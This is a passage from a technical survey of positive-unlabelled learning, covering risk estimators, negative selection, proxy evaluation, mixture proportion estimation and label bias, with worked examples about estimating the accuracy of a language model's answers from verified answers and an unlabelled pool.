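Adding the positives' part completes the estimate:

R(g) = α·E_p[ℓ(g)] + E_u[ℓ(−g)] − α·E_p[ℓ(−g)]

This is Lu and colleagues' two-pool formula with θ = 1 and θ′ = α. It assumes the case-control scheme, in which the unlabelled pool contains the full share α of positives.

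Suppose α is 0.7, and a classifier rejects 10% of the labelled positives and accepts 66% of the pool. With the error rate as the loss, the positives contribute 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the negatives contribute 0.66 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.03, so the estimated error rate is 0.10. In a pool of 1,000 answers, the classifier accepts 660. Under SCAR, it accepts 90% of the 700 true answers, or 630, so the other 30 it accepts must be false. It also rejects 70 true answers, for a total of 100 mistakes.

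Training needs a smooth loss instead of a count of errors, and the choice matters. In 2014 du Plessis and colleagues wrote the error rate in a shorter form,

R = 2α·(share of positives rejected) + (share of the pool accepted) − α

which any program that accepts class weights can minimise. They proved that replacing the counts with a smooth loss leaves this form correct if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. The hinge loss, the standard choice for support vector machines, fails this test and adds a penalty for confident scores on positives. The penalty grows with α. On images of the digits 0 and 7 with α = 0.9, training with the hinge loss gave an error of 9.92%, because the classifier accepted nearly everything. A loss that meets the condition, the ramp loss, gave 1.78%.

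Training with the ramp loss can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), by the same three researchers, avoids this problem with the three-term formula above. For losses such as the logistic loss, ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g) equals −g, so the two terms for positives combine into −α·E_p[g]. For a linear classifier, the objective is then convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

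The formula needs α, and an error in its estimate changes how heavily training penalises each kind of mistake. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that using an estimate α̂ gives mistakes on positives a weight of 2α̂ − α instead of α, while the weight for negatives stays at 1 − α. If α is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.6, the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, as if 62.5% of the answers were true. An estimate of 0.8 is equivalent to a share of 75%. But if the estimate is half the true share or less, the weight on positives is zero or negative, and accepting true answers does not lower the training loss. Pools with few positives are the most sensitive. With a true share of 0.2, an estimate of 0.1 is enough to make learning fail, though true answers usually form the larger class, which reduces this risk.

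An unlabelled pool can even be worth more than labelled negatives. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite an earlier result that, for fairly simple models, PU learning is likely to beat ordinary training on n_p positives and n_n negatives if

α/√n_p + 1/√n_u < (1 − α)/√n_n

With 1,000 labelled positives, 100,000 pool answers and α = 0.7, this holds as long as the alternative is fewer than about 140 labelled negatives.

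### Negative risk and overfitting

The estimate is unbiased for a classifier chosen in advance, but training a flexible network can push it below zero. Suppose the network memorises the labelled positives and accepts all of them, but accepts only 60% of the pool. With α = 0.7, the positives' part is zero and the negatives' part is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, so the estimated error rate is minus 10%. The network must be rejecting at least 100 of the pool's 700 true answers, so its real error rate is 10% or more. Further training pushes the network to reject even more of the pool, because each rejection lowers the estimate whether the answer is true or false.

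Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. The estimated training risk fell below zero. On test data, the network at first did better than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but by the end of training it did worse.

Their remedy is to stop the negatives' part from falling below zero:

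R_nn(g) = α·E_p[ℓ(g)] + max{0, E_u[ℓ(−g)] − α·E_p[ℓ(−g)]}

In the example, this replaces −0.10 with 0. For each small batch of labelled positives and pool items, the training algorithm computes the negatives' part of the risk. If the result is above a tolerance −β, the algorithm takes an ordinary step to reduce the full three-term risk. Otherwise it takes a step that raises the negatives' part, scaled by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which partly undoes the overfitting on that batch. The main experiments used β = 0 and γ = 1. This method is called nnPU, and the version without the limit is called uPU.

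The new estimate is biased upwards because it only ever replaces values with larger ones. Kiryo and colleagues proved that, for a fixed classifier with some real loss on negatives, this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. The classifier with a 10% error rate had a negatives' part of 0.03. With 1,000 labelled positives and 10,000 pool answers, a standard bound puts the chance that the estimate of this part falls below zero at no more than 5%, and doubling both samples lowers the bound to about 0.2%. These results don't carry over directly to a network in training, because training adjusts the network's scores to make the estimate low.

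The main experiment used four datasets, three of images or text and one numerical, with between 40% and 50% positives. Each had 1,000 labelled positives, and the whole training set, from 11,314 to 400,000 items, served as the unlabelled pool. Over ten random samples, uPU overfitted on all four datasets and nnPU did not. On three datasets, nnPU also had a lower test risk than ordinary training with the same positives and roughly 250 to 560 labelled negatives. It matched ordinary training on the fourth, a collection of newsgroup posts.

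Kiryo and colleagues tested nnPU with values of α up to 20% too low or too high, and the low values did more harm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a value 20% too high worked best. They suggest that a higher α makes the limit take effect more often and so reduces overfitting further. The value of α that trains the best network may therefore differ from the true one.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* that the limit solves only part of the problem. A network can still reduce E_u[ℓ(−g)] − α·E_p[ℓ(−g)] by giving labelled positives very confident scores, which increases the subtracted term, instead of learning to reject negatives. With an unbounded loss, such as the logarithmic loss, a few easy positives can outweigh the whole pool. They instead average the network's predictions over a batch from the pool and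 penalise the distance between that average and the expected share of positives.

### Picking likely negatives from the pool

Other methods avoid the subtraction by searching the pool for items that are almost certainly negative, then training an ordinary classifier on these and the labelled positives. *Automated Machine Learning for Positive-Unlabelled Learning* (2024) calls this two-step framework the most popular approach to PU learning.

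The "spy" technique is one way to do the first step. The company hides some of its verified answers, the spies, in the pool and trains a classifier to separate the remaining verified answers from the pool. Any pool answer that scores lower than every spy is probably false. Under SCAR, a true answer in the pool has the same chance as each spy of getting the lowest score, so with 30 spies about one true answer in 31 scores below them all. In a pool with 700 true and 300 false answers, that is about 23 true answers. If 180 of the false answers also score below every spy, the selected group is 89% false. With only five spies, about 117 true answers would be selected, and the same 180 false answers would make up only 61% of the group.

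Bekker and Davis list more than a dozen other ways to select likely negatives from the unlabelled pool, many of them developed for sorting documents. The Rocchio method computes one typical vector for the labelled documents and another for the unlabelled ones, then selects the unlabelled documents closer to the second vector. Another method finds words that are more common in the positives than in the pool and selects the documents that contain none of them. A third clusters all the items and selects the clusters that contain no labelled positives.

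The second step often runs in rounds. A classifier trained on the positives and the selected negatives sorts the rest of the pool, the items it rejects are added to the negatives, and the classifier is trained again. Early mistakes can cause more mistakes in later rounds, so some versions stop when the classifier rejects more than 5% of the labelled positives.

Selection assumes that the classes are separable, meaning that some classifier could sort them perfectly, and that similar items tend to have the same label. If true and false answers overlap, the negatives that are easiest to identify are unlike those near the boundary, so a classifier trained on them may put the boundary in the wrong place. The risk formula doesn't need separable classes, because it uses only averages. The first step also needs enough labelled positives, and Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning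 from imbalanced data*, consider this a common weakness when positives are rare.

Elkan and Noto cite a 2003 comparison, using support vector machines on text, in which selecting likely negatives did worse than giving all unlabelled items a reduced weight. They also note that selection is a special case of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

Selection works better than the risk formula when the classes are well separated and the formula's assumptions fail. Many selection methods do not need α. They also depend less on the sampling scheme, since a false answer is a good negative example however the positives were collected. They also tolerate a common departure from SCAR in which positives that resemble negatives are less likely to be labelled. Bekker and Davis show that the labelled-versus-unlabelled classifier still ranks items correctly in that case, so the lowest-ranked items are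 still the most likely to be negative. The risk formula would use averages over positives that are unusually easy to tell from negatives.

### Comparing the methods without labelled negatives

Published comparisons of PU methods are hard to interpret because researchers often tuned the methods with information that a PU user would not have. Researchers normally use a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training, but PU learning has no labelled negatives to put in one. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviews 51 articles that proposed PU methods and points out that many standard measures cannot be computed exactly without full labels.

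One older substitute, which does not require α, squares the share of labelled positives that a classifier accepts and divides the result by the share of the pool that it accepts. The classifier from the earlier example scores 0.9²/0.66, or 1.23. A classifier that accepts everything scores 1, and a perfect one scores 1/0.7, or 1.43.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 methods using two other substitutes. Proxy accuracy is

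2α·(share of labelled positives accepted) + (share of the pool rejected)

and its expected value is the accuracy plus α. For the same classifier it is 1.4 × 0.9 + 0.34 = 1.60, which is 0.90 + 0.70. Proxy AUROC treats the whole pool as negative and needs no α. By the relation that Menon and colleagues proved for two pools, the score with the highest expected proxy AUROC also has the highest real one. The researchers trained each method with randomly chosen settings, kept the version that did best on a proxy, and measured it on a test set with true labels. As a reference they repeated the selection with true validation labels.

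Tuning with proxy accuracy instead of true labels made a large difference for some methods. Holistic-PU, a 2023 method that selects likely negatives, fell from 81.8% accuracy to 50.2% on one CIFAR-10 task. Half of the test items were positive, so 50.2% was no better than guessing. nnPU fell only from 82.4% to 82.0%.

The right proxy also depends on the goal. On the same task, a method called P3MIX-E, tuned by proxy AUROC, had an AUROC of 92.6% but an accuracy of exactly 50%. It ranked the images well, but its threshold put all of them into one class. Proxy AUROC doesn't reveal a bad threshold because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

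Wang and colleagues found a second source of unfairness in the sampling schemes. Most published tests take the labelled positives out of the pool, as in the single-training-set scheme, but uPU, nnPU and their relatives assume that the pool still has the full share α of positives. Putting the labelled positives back when computing the pool's average loss during training corrects this. On the CIFAR-10 task, this raised the accuracy of uPU from 80.2% to 85.9% and that of nnPU from 82.0% to 85.5%. However, it did not improve nnPU's ranking, as its AUROC fell by 0.4 to 2.7 points on the four image tasks.

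The next table gives accuracies on those four tasks, two from CIFAR-10 and two from ImageNette. ImageNette is a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished categories. The researchers tuned every method by proxy accuracy. CVIR is a selection method that leaves out the pool items most likely to be positive and trains on the rest as negatives. The figures for uPU and nnPU include the correction.

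| Task | Best method | CVIR | nnPU | uPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first split | Dist-PU, 87.1% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10, second split | PUSB, 79.1% | 78.5% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| ImageNette, first split | P3MIX-C, 78.8% | 78.8% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| ImageNette, second split | CVIR, 76.6% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 72.6% |

A different method did best on each of the four tasks, and Wang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere and that some early, simple ones are good. Dist-PU did best on the first task but came far behind on the other three. Many of the gaps between methods are also no larger than the variation between runs, which was often between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

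The results favour CVIR over nnPU more clearly for ranking. CVIR's AUROC was higher on all four tasks, by 1.1 to 3.0 points over nnPU without the correction, which ranked better than nnPU with it. So good selection can beat risk correction with deep networks and well-separated image classes, in contrast to the older result with support vector machines. The Holistic-PU results show that this does not hold for all selection methods. None of these tests used language-model embeddings. A small probe on embeddings has less room to overfit than a deep image network, and true and false answers may overlap more than the image classes did.

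### A network pretrained on PU problems

All the methods so far train a new classifier for each dataset. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces PUICL, a single network trained to solve PU problems in general. PUICL is a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 1.23 million parameters. It takes the labelled positives and the pool as input and returns a probability for each pool item in a single pass, with no further training.

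PUICL learned only from artificial datasets. For each dataset, a randomly generated network produced items with 5 to 20 features and a hidden true label. The researchers revealed 100 to 300 of the positives and trained PUICL to predict the hidden labels of the remaining items. By the end of training, the share of positives in the pool varied between 10% and 90%. The 100,000 training steps took about 15 hours on two graphics processors.

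PUICL adapts the design to PU data in two ways. First, it marks pool items with a separate learned code for "unlabelled". Earlier networks of this kind fill in an unknown label with the average of the known ones, which would mark every pool item as positive because all the known labels in PU data are positive. Second, PUICL compares all pool items with one another, since the make-up of the pool is part of the evidence. Earlier networks process each test item independently of the others.

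Liu and colleagues tested it on 20 tasks made from real tables of data, most with about 200 labelled positives and a pool of 400 positives and 400 negatives.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PUICL | 88.2% | 80.2% |
| uLSIF | 84.1% | not reported |
| (TED)ⁿ | 83.2% | 78.6% |
| EMPU | 82.4% | 73.6% |
| VPU | 75.2% | 69.4% |

(TED)ⁿ combines CVIR with an estimate of the pool's composition. uLSIF estimates the ratio between two distributions and was not designed for PU learning. On the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms, PUICL and (TED)ⁿ were nearly equal, at 0.758 and 0.759. The comparison does not include nnPU, and VPU scored exactly 50% on three tasks, which suggests that its training failed there. VPU did much better in the tests by Wang and colleagues, reaching 84.9% accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task even without the correction for the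 sampling scheme.

PUICL assumes SCAR because all of its training data satisfied that assumption, and it does not estimate α. Its training datasets had at most 20 features, and Liu and colleagues do not guarantee its performance on data with more. To stay within that range, the company would have to compress each embedding from about 4,000 numbers to 20 while preserving whatever separates true answers from false ones.

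## Estimating the share of positives in the mixture

Most PU methods need α, the share of positives in the pool, to compute the risk or to set a threshold. When the pool consists of a model's answers, α is also the model's accuracy, which a company may want to know even if it never sorts the answers. Mixture proportion estimation is the task of estimating α from labelled positives and an unlabelled pool.

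### An upper bound on the share

Suppose a region of the embedding space contains 40% of the company's verified true answers and 30% of its pool. Under SCAR, the region also contains about 40% of all the true answers in the pool. If 80% of the pool were true, true answers in the region would make up 0.8 × 40%, or 32%, of the pool, but the region holds only 30% of it. The share of true answers can therefore be at most 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Every region gives such a bound, and the smallest one is the tightest:

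α ≤ minimum over regions S of P_pool(S) / P_true(S)

The verified answers and the pool give no lower bound on α. If α = 0.75 fits them, so does α = 0.5, because we can move a random third of the pool's true answers into the false class. The remaining true answers still follow P_true, and the false class now contains some answers that look true. Moving all of the true answers gives α = 0, which also fits.

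If the company took the verified answers from the pool, the bound applies only to the answers that remain, and the company has to add the verified ones back. In the earlier example, 65% of the 860 remaining answers is 559, and adding the 140 verified ones gives 699, or about 70% of the original 1,000.

### Irreducibility

Estimators return the smallest ratio as their value of α, so they are correct only if the bound is exact. Blanchard, Lee and Scott gave the condition for this in 2010 and named it irreducibility. It holds if the negatives contain no hidden portion distributed like the positives, so that one cannot write

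P_false = β·P_true + (1 − β)·Q

for any β above zero and any distribution Q. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, show that this is equivalent to a condition on individual items. Some items must be positive with a probability of 1, or as close to 1 as one likes, given their features.

Irreducibility can hold even when the two classes overlap everywhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two Gaussians with different centres, where the positives are spread at least as widely as the negatives. Far enough out on the positives' side, almost every item is positive. If the negatives are spread more widely, no such place exists and irreducibility fails.

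Irreducibility alone does not guarantee any rate of convergence, since the region that identifies α may be tiny. Most guarantees therefore require a stronger condition, such as an anchor set, a region that contains a fixed fraction of the positives and no negatives. The error then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample. Elkan and Noto's estimate requires the strictest condition, that the classes do not overlap.

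Consider a pool of 500 true and 500 false answers in which 100 of the false ones, or 20%, are indistinguishable from true ones. The pool then contains 600 answers distributed like the true ones, so the smallest ratio is at least 0.6. If the other 400 false answers leave some region clear, the estimate tends to exactly 0.6 as the samples grow. In general it tends to

α + (1 − α)·β

where β is the largest fraction of the negatives that is distributed like the positives. More data does not remove this error. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, point out that users can't readily check the assumption either, because they have no sample of negatives.

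By the same formula, the estimated error rate is (1 − α)(1 − β), so it leaves out the fraction β of false answers that look just like true ones. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and half of its errors look just like true answers, its estimated error rate is 5%.

### Kernel embeddings

One way to find the smallest ratio is to try candidate shares, subtracting κ·P_true from P_pool for each candidate κ and rescaling what is left. The remainder is a valid distribution unless κ is too large, in which case some region has a negative probability. In the example above, a candidate of 0.8 leaves the region with 30% − 32% = −2% before rescaling.

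Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, use a kernel, which measures how similar two items are, to represent each distribution as a point in a feature space. This lets them test candidate shares without dividing the input space into regions. For each candidate, they subtract that share of positives from the mixture and compute the distance from the remainder to the nearest valid distribution over the sampled items. This distance stays near zero up to the true share and then rises. They estimate the share by using binary search to find where the slope of the distance crosses a threshold.

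The method's error provably shrinks as 1/√n under a condition similar to an anchor set. On six standard datasets with samples of 400 to 3,200 items, the method matched or beat its competitors on all but one. The paper's implementation searches only for shares of positives up to 0.9, so it would understate the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time.

### Best-bin estimation

With embeddings of 4,000 numbers, there are so many possible regions that some will have a low ratio by chance. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin and Long, 2018) reduces the problem to one dimension by training a classifier to separate labelled positives from the pool, then working only with its scores.

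Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, developed this idea into best-bin estimation, which has five steps:

1. Train a classifier to separate positives from the pool, using part of the data.
2. Score the held-out positives and the held-out pool items.
3. For every threshold, compute q_p and q_u, the fractions of positives and of pool items that score above it. These items are the "top bin".
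4. Choose the threshold with the smallest value of q_u/q_p plus a margin for sampling error.
5. Return q_u/q_p at that threshold, without the margin.

The margin is

(1 + γ)/q_p · ( √(log(4/δ)/(2n_u)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2n_p)) )

where n_p and n_u are the numbers of held-out positives and pool items, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and γ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. Because the margin is divided by q_p, small bins carry a large penalty. The next table shows an invented case with α = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 held-out items of each kind.

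| Positives above threshold | Pool above threshold | Ratio | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 8.68 | 9.18 |
| 40% | 28% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 59% | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

The lowest ratio, 0.50, is due to chance because the smallest bin contains five pool answers instead of the expected seven. The method chooses the third row and returns 0.74, which is slightly too high because a tenth of the false answers also score above this threshold. With 10,000 items of each kind, the margins would be about a third as large, and the method would choose the second row, whose bin contains only true answers, by a small difference.

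Garg and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the smallest ratio at any threshold by no more than a constant times

(1/q_p)·( √(log(4/δ)/n_u) + √(log(4/δ)/n_p) )

provided that the samples are large enough. Here q_p is the fraction of positives in the best bin. If that bin contains no negatives, the estimate converges to α. If it contains a fraction q_n of the negatives, the estimate can exceed α by a further (1 − α)·q_n/q_p, which is 0.3 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.04, in the third row. The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound. The classifier's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities either, as long as its highest scores go almost only to positives.

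### Alternating with classifier training

A flexible network trained to separate positives from the pool eventually memorises the pool's positives as negatives, so they drop out of the top bin and the estimate of α gets worse. Garg and colleagues' full method, (TED)ⁿ, counters this by repeating three steps: estimating α on the held-out data, setting aside that fraction of the training pool, highest scores first, and training the network for one pass to separate the labelled positives from the rest of the pool. A better estimate removes more hidden positives from the negatives, which improves the classifier and makes its top bin purer.

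In the main experiments, (TED)ⁿ began with 100 passes of ordinary training, because early estimates of α are often close to 1, and using them would discard the whole pool. The theory covers only part of the alternation. Garg and colleagues show that the training objective leads to a perfect classifier when α is fixed and correct and the classes are perfectly separable, but they have no such result for overlapping classes.

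The next table gives the mean absolute error in α when the true value was 0.5. Elkan and Noto's method and best-bin estimation on its own had an advantage, because the researchers used true labels to choose when to stop training the classifier for these two methods.

| Task | (TED)ⁿ | Best bin alone | Kernel method | Elkan and Noto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, two groups of five classes | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.168 | 0.192 |
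| Photographs of dogs and cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.331 | 0.226 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 0.008 | 0.011 | not tested | 0.12 |

These errors can be compared with those from checking n random items by hand, which gives a mean absolute error of about 0.4/√n when α is 0.5. (TED)ⁿ was as accurate as about 240 hand checks on the two groups of photographs, only 26 on dogs and cats, and about 2,500 on film reviews. It also needed thousands of labelled positives for each task.

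The quality of the estimate depends on the classifier. The photograph results in the table come from a network designed for images. With a plain fully connected network, (TED)ⁿ had an error of 0.225 on the first task, compared with 0.177 for best-bin estimation alone. Garg and colleagues also left high values of α out of their photograph and film-review tests because every method gave trivial results at those values. This is a concern for model answers because most of them may be true, which would make α high.

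*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the PU risk to train a model that writes radiology reports, so it too needs a known or estimated share of positives. Here the share is the fraction of images that show a finding, not the fraction of true statements. Radiologists leave some visible findings out of their reports, so a finding that a report does not mention is unlabelled rather than absent. In one comparison with radiologists' own annotations, the reports omitted 14 of 32 enlarged hearts.

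### Correcting for negatives that look positive

Yao and colleagues proposed regrouping to reduce the error when irreducibility fails. It moves some of the most positive-looking pool items into the sample of positives, so that some region contains only the altered positives. In their example, the true share was 0.5 and the usual estimate was 0.7, and regrouping brought the estimate to within about 0.01 of the true share. But Zhu and colleagues showed that the practical version of regrouping underestimates α when irreducibility holds. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026), which covers the harder case of two pools with unknown shares, also notes that regrouping does not converge to the right value.

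Zhu and colleagues' alternative uses outside knowledge. If s is the highest probability of being positive within some region, then α equals s times the smallest ratio inside that region. In the pool with 100 deceptive false answers, the answers that look most likely to be true are true with probability 500/600, and multiplying this by the smallest ratio, 0.6, gives the correct share of 0.5. Their algorithm randomly discards pool items in the region to match an upper bound on s. It then runs any standard estimator on the rest and multiplies the result by the fraction of the pool it kept. With enough data, a loose bound corrects less of the error than a tight one but never adds to it.

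They tested four estimators on ten problems that violate irreducibility. In most of these problems, they had moved 10% or 20% of the positives into the negative class. Their correction reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 cases, whereas regrouping increased it in 22. The correction requires knowledge that differs between applications. In radiation measurements, for example, that knowledge came from the physics of background radiation.

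A company could estimate α, the share of true answers in the pool, by checking a sample of answers from one region. By Bayes' rule, α is the fraction of answers in the region that are true, multiplied by the ratio of the pool's mass in the region (the fraction of the pool that falls there) to the positives' mass there. If the ratio is 0.75 and 93% of the checked answers are true, α is about 0.70. When both masses are known precisely, this example takes about a sixth as many checks as an equally precise estimate from random sampling of the whole pool. The method also does not depend on irreducibility.

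### What an error of 0.1 does to the PU risk

The estimated PU risk changes in proportion to the error in α. With the error rate as the loss, raising the assumed share by 0.1 changes the risk by 0.1 times the difference between the fraction of positives that the classifier rejects and the fraction that it accepts. Consider two classifiers when the true share is 0.7:

| Classifier | True answers rejected | False answers accepted | Risk with α = 0.6 | Risk with α = 0.7 | Risk with α = 0.8 |
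|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 0.300 | 0.220 | 0.140 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.285 | 0.235 | 0.185 |

An error of 0.1 in the assumed share changes the estimated risk of A by 0.08 and that of B by 0.05. A is slightly better at the correct share, but someone who assumed 0.6 would choose B. Assuming 0.8 would still favour A, but it would make both classifiers look better than they are.

An error in α also changes which answers pass the threshold. Under the case-control scheme, the probability that an answer is true is proportional to α, so assuming α is 0.8 when it is really 0.7 multiplies every estimated probability by 8/7. An answer whose real probability is 45% would get an estimate of 51%, and a threshold of one half would accept it.

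Overestimating the share of positives is often harmless in training, as Kiryo and colleagues found with nnPU. When irreducibility fails, the estimate is too high, but a classifier trained with it may still be good. The estimate is more misleading as a measure of the model's accuracy, because it makes the model look more reliable than it is.

### Whether irreducibility holds for model answers

The tests above used images, tables of data, simulated radiation and film reviews, so applying their results to model answers is an inference. Irreducibility requires some kind of true answer that false answers almost never resemble in the embeddings. A common myth may break this condition if the model learned it from its training text as firmly as a fact, because the myth's embedding may then look like that of any well-known fact.

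The condition fails only if false answers resemble true ones everywhere, so a few such misconceptions do not violate it. If the myths look like answers to trivia questions but never like correct arithmetic, arithmetic can still serve as an anchor set. The estimator must still find that region, and if the region contains only 2% of the true answers, best-bin estimation will probably select a larger, less pure bin because of the sampling margin.

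In a pool that is 70% true, the estimate would approach 0.73 if a tenth of the false answers were indistinguishable from true ones, and 0.85 if half were. A biased sample of verified answers can instead make the estimate too low. If easy facts make up 20% of the pool but 40% of the verified answers, the ratio of those two shares is 0.5, even if 70% of the pool is true.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled outputs

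A company that already knows α for last month's pool can estimate it for this month's without new labels. If only the proportions of the two classes have changed, the share of false answers is proportional to the distance between the pool's distribution and that of the verified answers. For example, if 30% of last month's answers were false and this month's pool is two thirds as far from the verified answers as last month's was, 20% of this month's answers are false. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) uses kernel embeddings to estimate a changed share and gives a computable bound on the error.

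Other researchers estimate accuracy from agreement between models, without any verified answers. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) assume that each question has one hidden correct answer. They also assume that each model gives this answer with a fixed probability, called its reliability, and otherwise picks one of the other candidate answers at random. They use the expectation-maximisation algorithm to estimate these reliabilities from the unlabelled answers alone. With a fixed set of at least three possible answers, the responses determine the reliabilities if at least three models differ from random guessing and their errors are independent. Swapping "true" and "false" was a problem with the three programs that voted on each answer, but it isn't here because wrong answers are spread over several alternatives.

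Rozza and colleagues tested the method on 1,560 questions with nine small models. Weighting the models by their estimated reliabilities gave 76.9% correct answers, 2.0 percentage points more than the best single model. Weights fitted to labelled questions did not do significantly better. But weights can work well even when the reliability estimates are inaccurate, and Rozza and colleagues caution that their estimates may differ from the models' true accuracies.

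Shared misconceptions can make such estimates too high. Suppose several models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and make independent errors. Two of them agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 52%, of the questions. If a shared misconception instead leads all the models to the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions, their accuracy falls to 63% but their agreement rises to about 57%. Someone who still assumed independent errors would infer an accuracy of 74% from that agreement. Rozza and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which a group of language models may tend to give the same wrong answer.

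*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that, without assumptions like these, estimating a classifier's inaccuracy requires a minimum number of labelled items, no matter how many unlabelled items the evaluator uses. This minimum is higher when the rules that might have produced the labels are more flexible.

Unlabelled outputs can improve estimates based on a few labels. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) combines 50 to 200 labels with inexpensive signals, such as a judge model's verdicts, to estimate how a model's performance varies across questions. For Claude Haiku 3 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the best method with 50 labels had about a sixth of the mean squared error of using the labels alone. Another method had an error about 40% larger than using the labels alone.

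## Using verified answers and normal data as the labelled positives

When a company applies PU learning to a log of model answers, the labels it already has usually determine which class to call positive. If editors have confirmed some answers as true, true answers are the positives. If the company has a list of confirmed errors instead, false answers are the positives, and every formula works with the two classes swapped.

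| Source of labels | Positive class | Rest of the pool | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that editors verified | True | Unchecked answers, true and false | Editors favour facts that are quick to look up |
| Errors that editors confirmed | False | Unnoticed errors and true answers | Editors notice blatant errors more often |
| User reports | False | Unreported errors and true answers | Some reports are mistaken |

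Suppose users report 60 of the 1,000 answers as wrong, and 45 of those really are wrong. The labelled sample is then also a mixture, with 75% false answers, so the PU formulas no longer apply. The formula for two pools still applies if the company checks enough reports to estimate the 75% figure and if reported errors resemble unreported ones.

A company with both verified answers and confirmed errors can find upper and lower limits on its model's accuracy. Verified answers give an upper limit on the share of true answers, as described above, and confirmed errors give an upper limit on the share of false ones in the same way. If at most 75% of the answers are true and at most 35% are false, then between 65% and 75% are true. Both upper limits assume SCAR, the condition that every positive is equally likely to have a label.

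Some PU data exist only because someone discarded the negative labels. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results. Editors who save only the answers they confirm lose information in the same way, and theory suggests that this loss matters. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that detecting hallucinations is typically impossible for a detector trained only on correct statements, but possible for one that also has labelled false statements. PU learning lies between these cases because its unlabelled pool contains false statements that are not marked as false. Such a pool can be described as a set of noisy negative examples, and the paper leaves open whether detection remains possible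 with those.

### When editors verify easy questions more often

Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are to easy questions and half to hard ones. Editors check 40% of the easy answers but 5% of the hard ones, and record only the answers that turn out to be true.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 500 |
| True answers | 400 | 300 |
| Verified answers | 160 | 15 |
| Verified, as a share of all answers | 32% | 3% |
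| Estimated probability of being true | 128% | 12% |
| Real probability of being true | 80% | 60% |

The editors have verified 175 of the 700 true answers, so the label frequency c is 0.25. Under SCAR, dividing the share of answers that are verified by c gives the probability that an answer is true. Here that gives an impossible 128% for easy questions and 12% for hard ones. With a threshold of one half, the classifier rejects all 500 hard answers, including 300 true ones. It sorts 60% of the log correctly, whereas accepting every answer would sort 70% correctly.

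Better features do not remove the problem. Suppose an answer to an easy question has a 30% chance of being true, and an answer to a hard question has a 95% chance. If true answers are labelled 40% of the time for easy questions and 5% of the time for hard ones, the first answer has a 12% chance of being labelled (0.4 × 0.3) and the second about 5% (0.05 × 0.95). The classifier therefore ranks the answer that is probably false above the one that is almost certainly true.

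The PU risk also fails. A classifier that accepts all easy answers and rejects all hard ones makes 400 mistakes, an error rate of 40%. But because it accepts 91% of the verified answers and only half of the pool, the unbiased formula estimates its error rate at −8%. A perfect truth detector would get an estimate of 0%, so minimising the estimate would select the classifier that only detects easy questions. The non-negative version raises the estimate to 6%, still far below the true 40%.

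Held-out verified answers do not expose the mistake, because they have the same bias. Proxy accuracy, the substitute for validation described earlier, is higher for the detector of easy questions (1.78) than for the perfect truth detector (1.70). Subtracting α from 1.78 gives an accuracy of 108%, so an attentive user would notice that an assumption had failed. With a milder bias, all these numbers could look plausible.

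### Correcting for biased labels

Most remedies replace the constant c with a propensity score, the probability that a positive with given features receives a label:

e(x) = P(labelled | x, positive)

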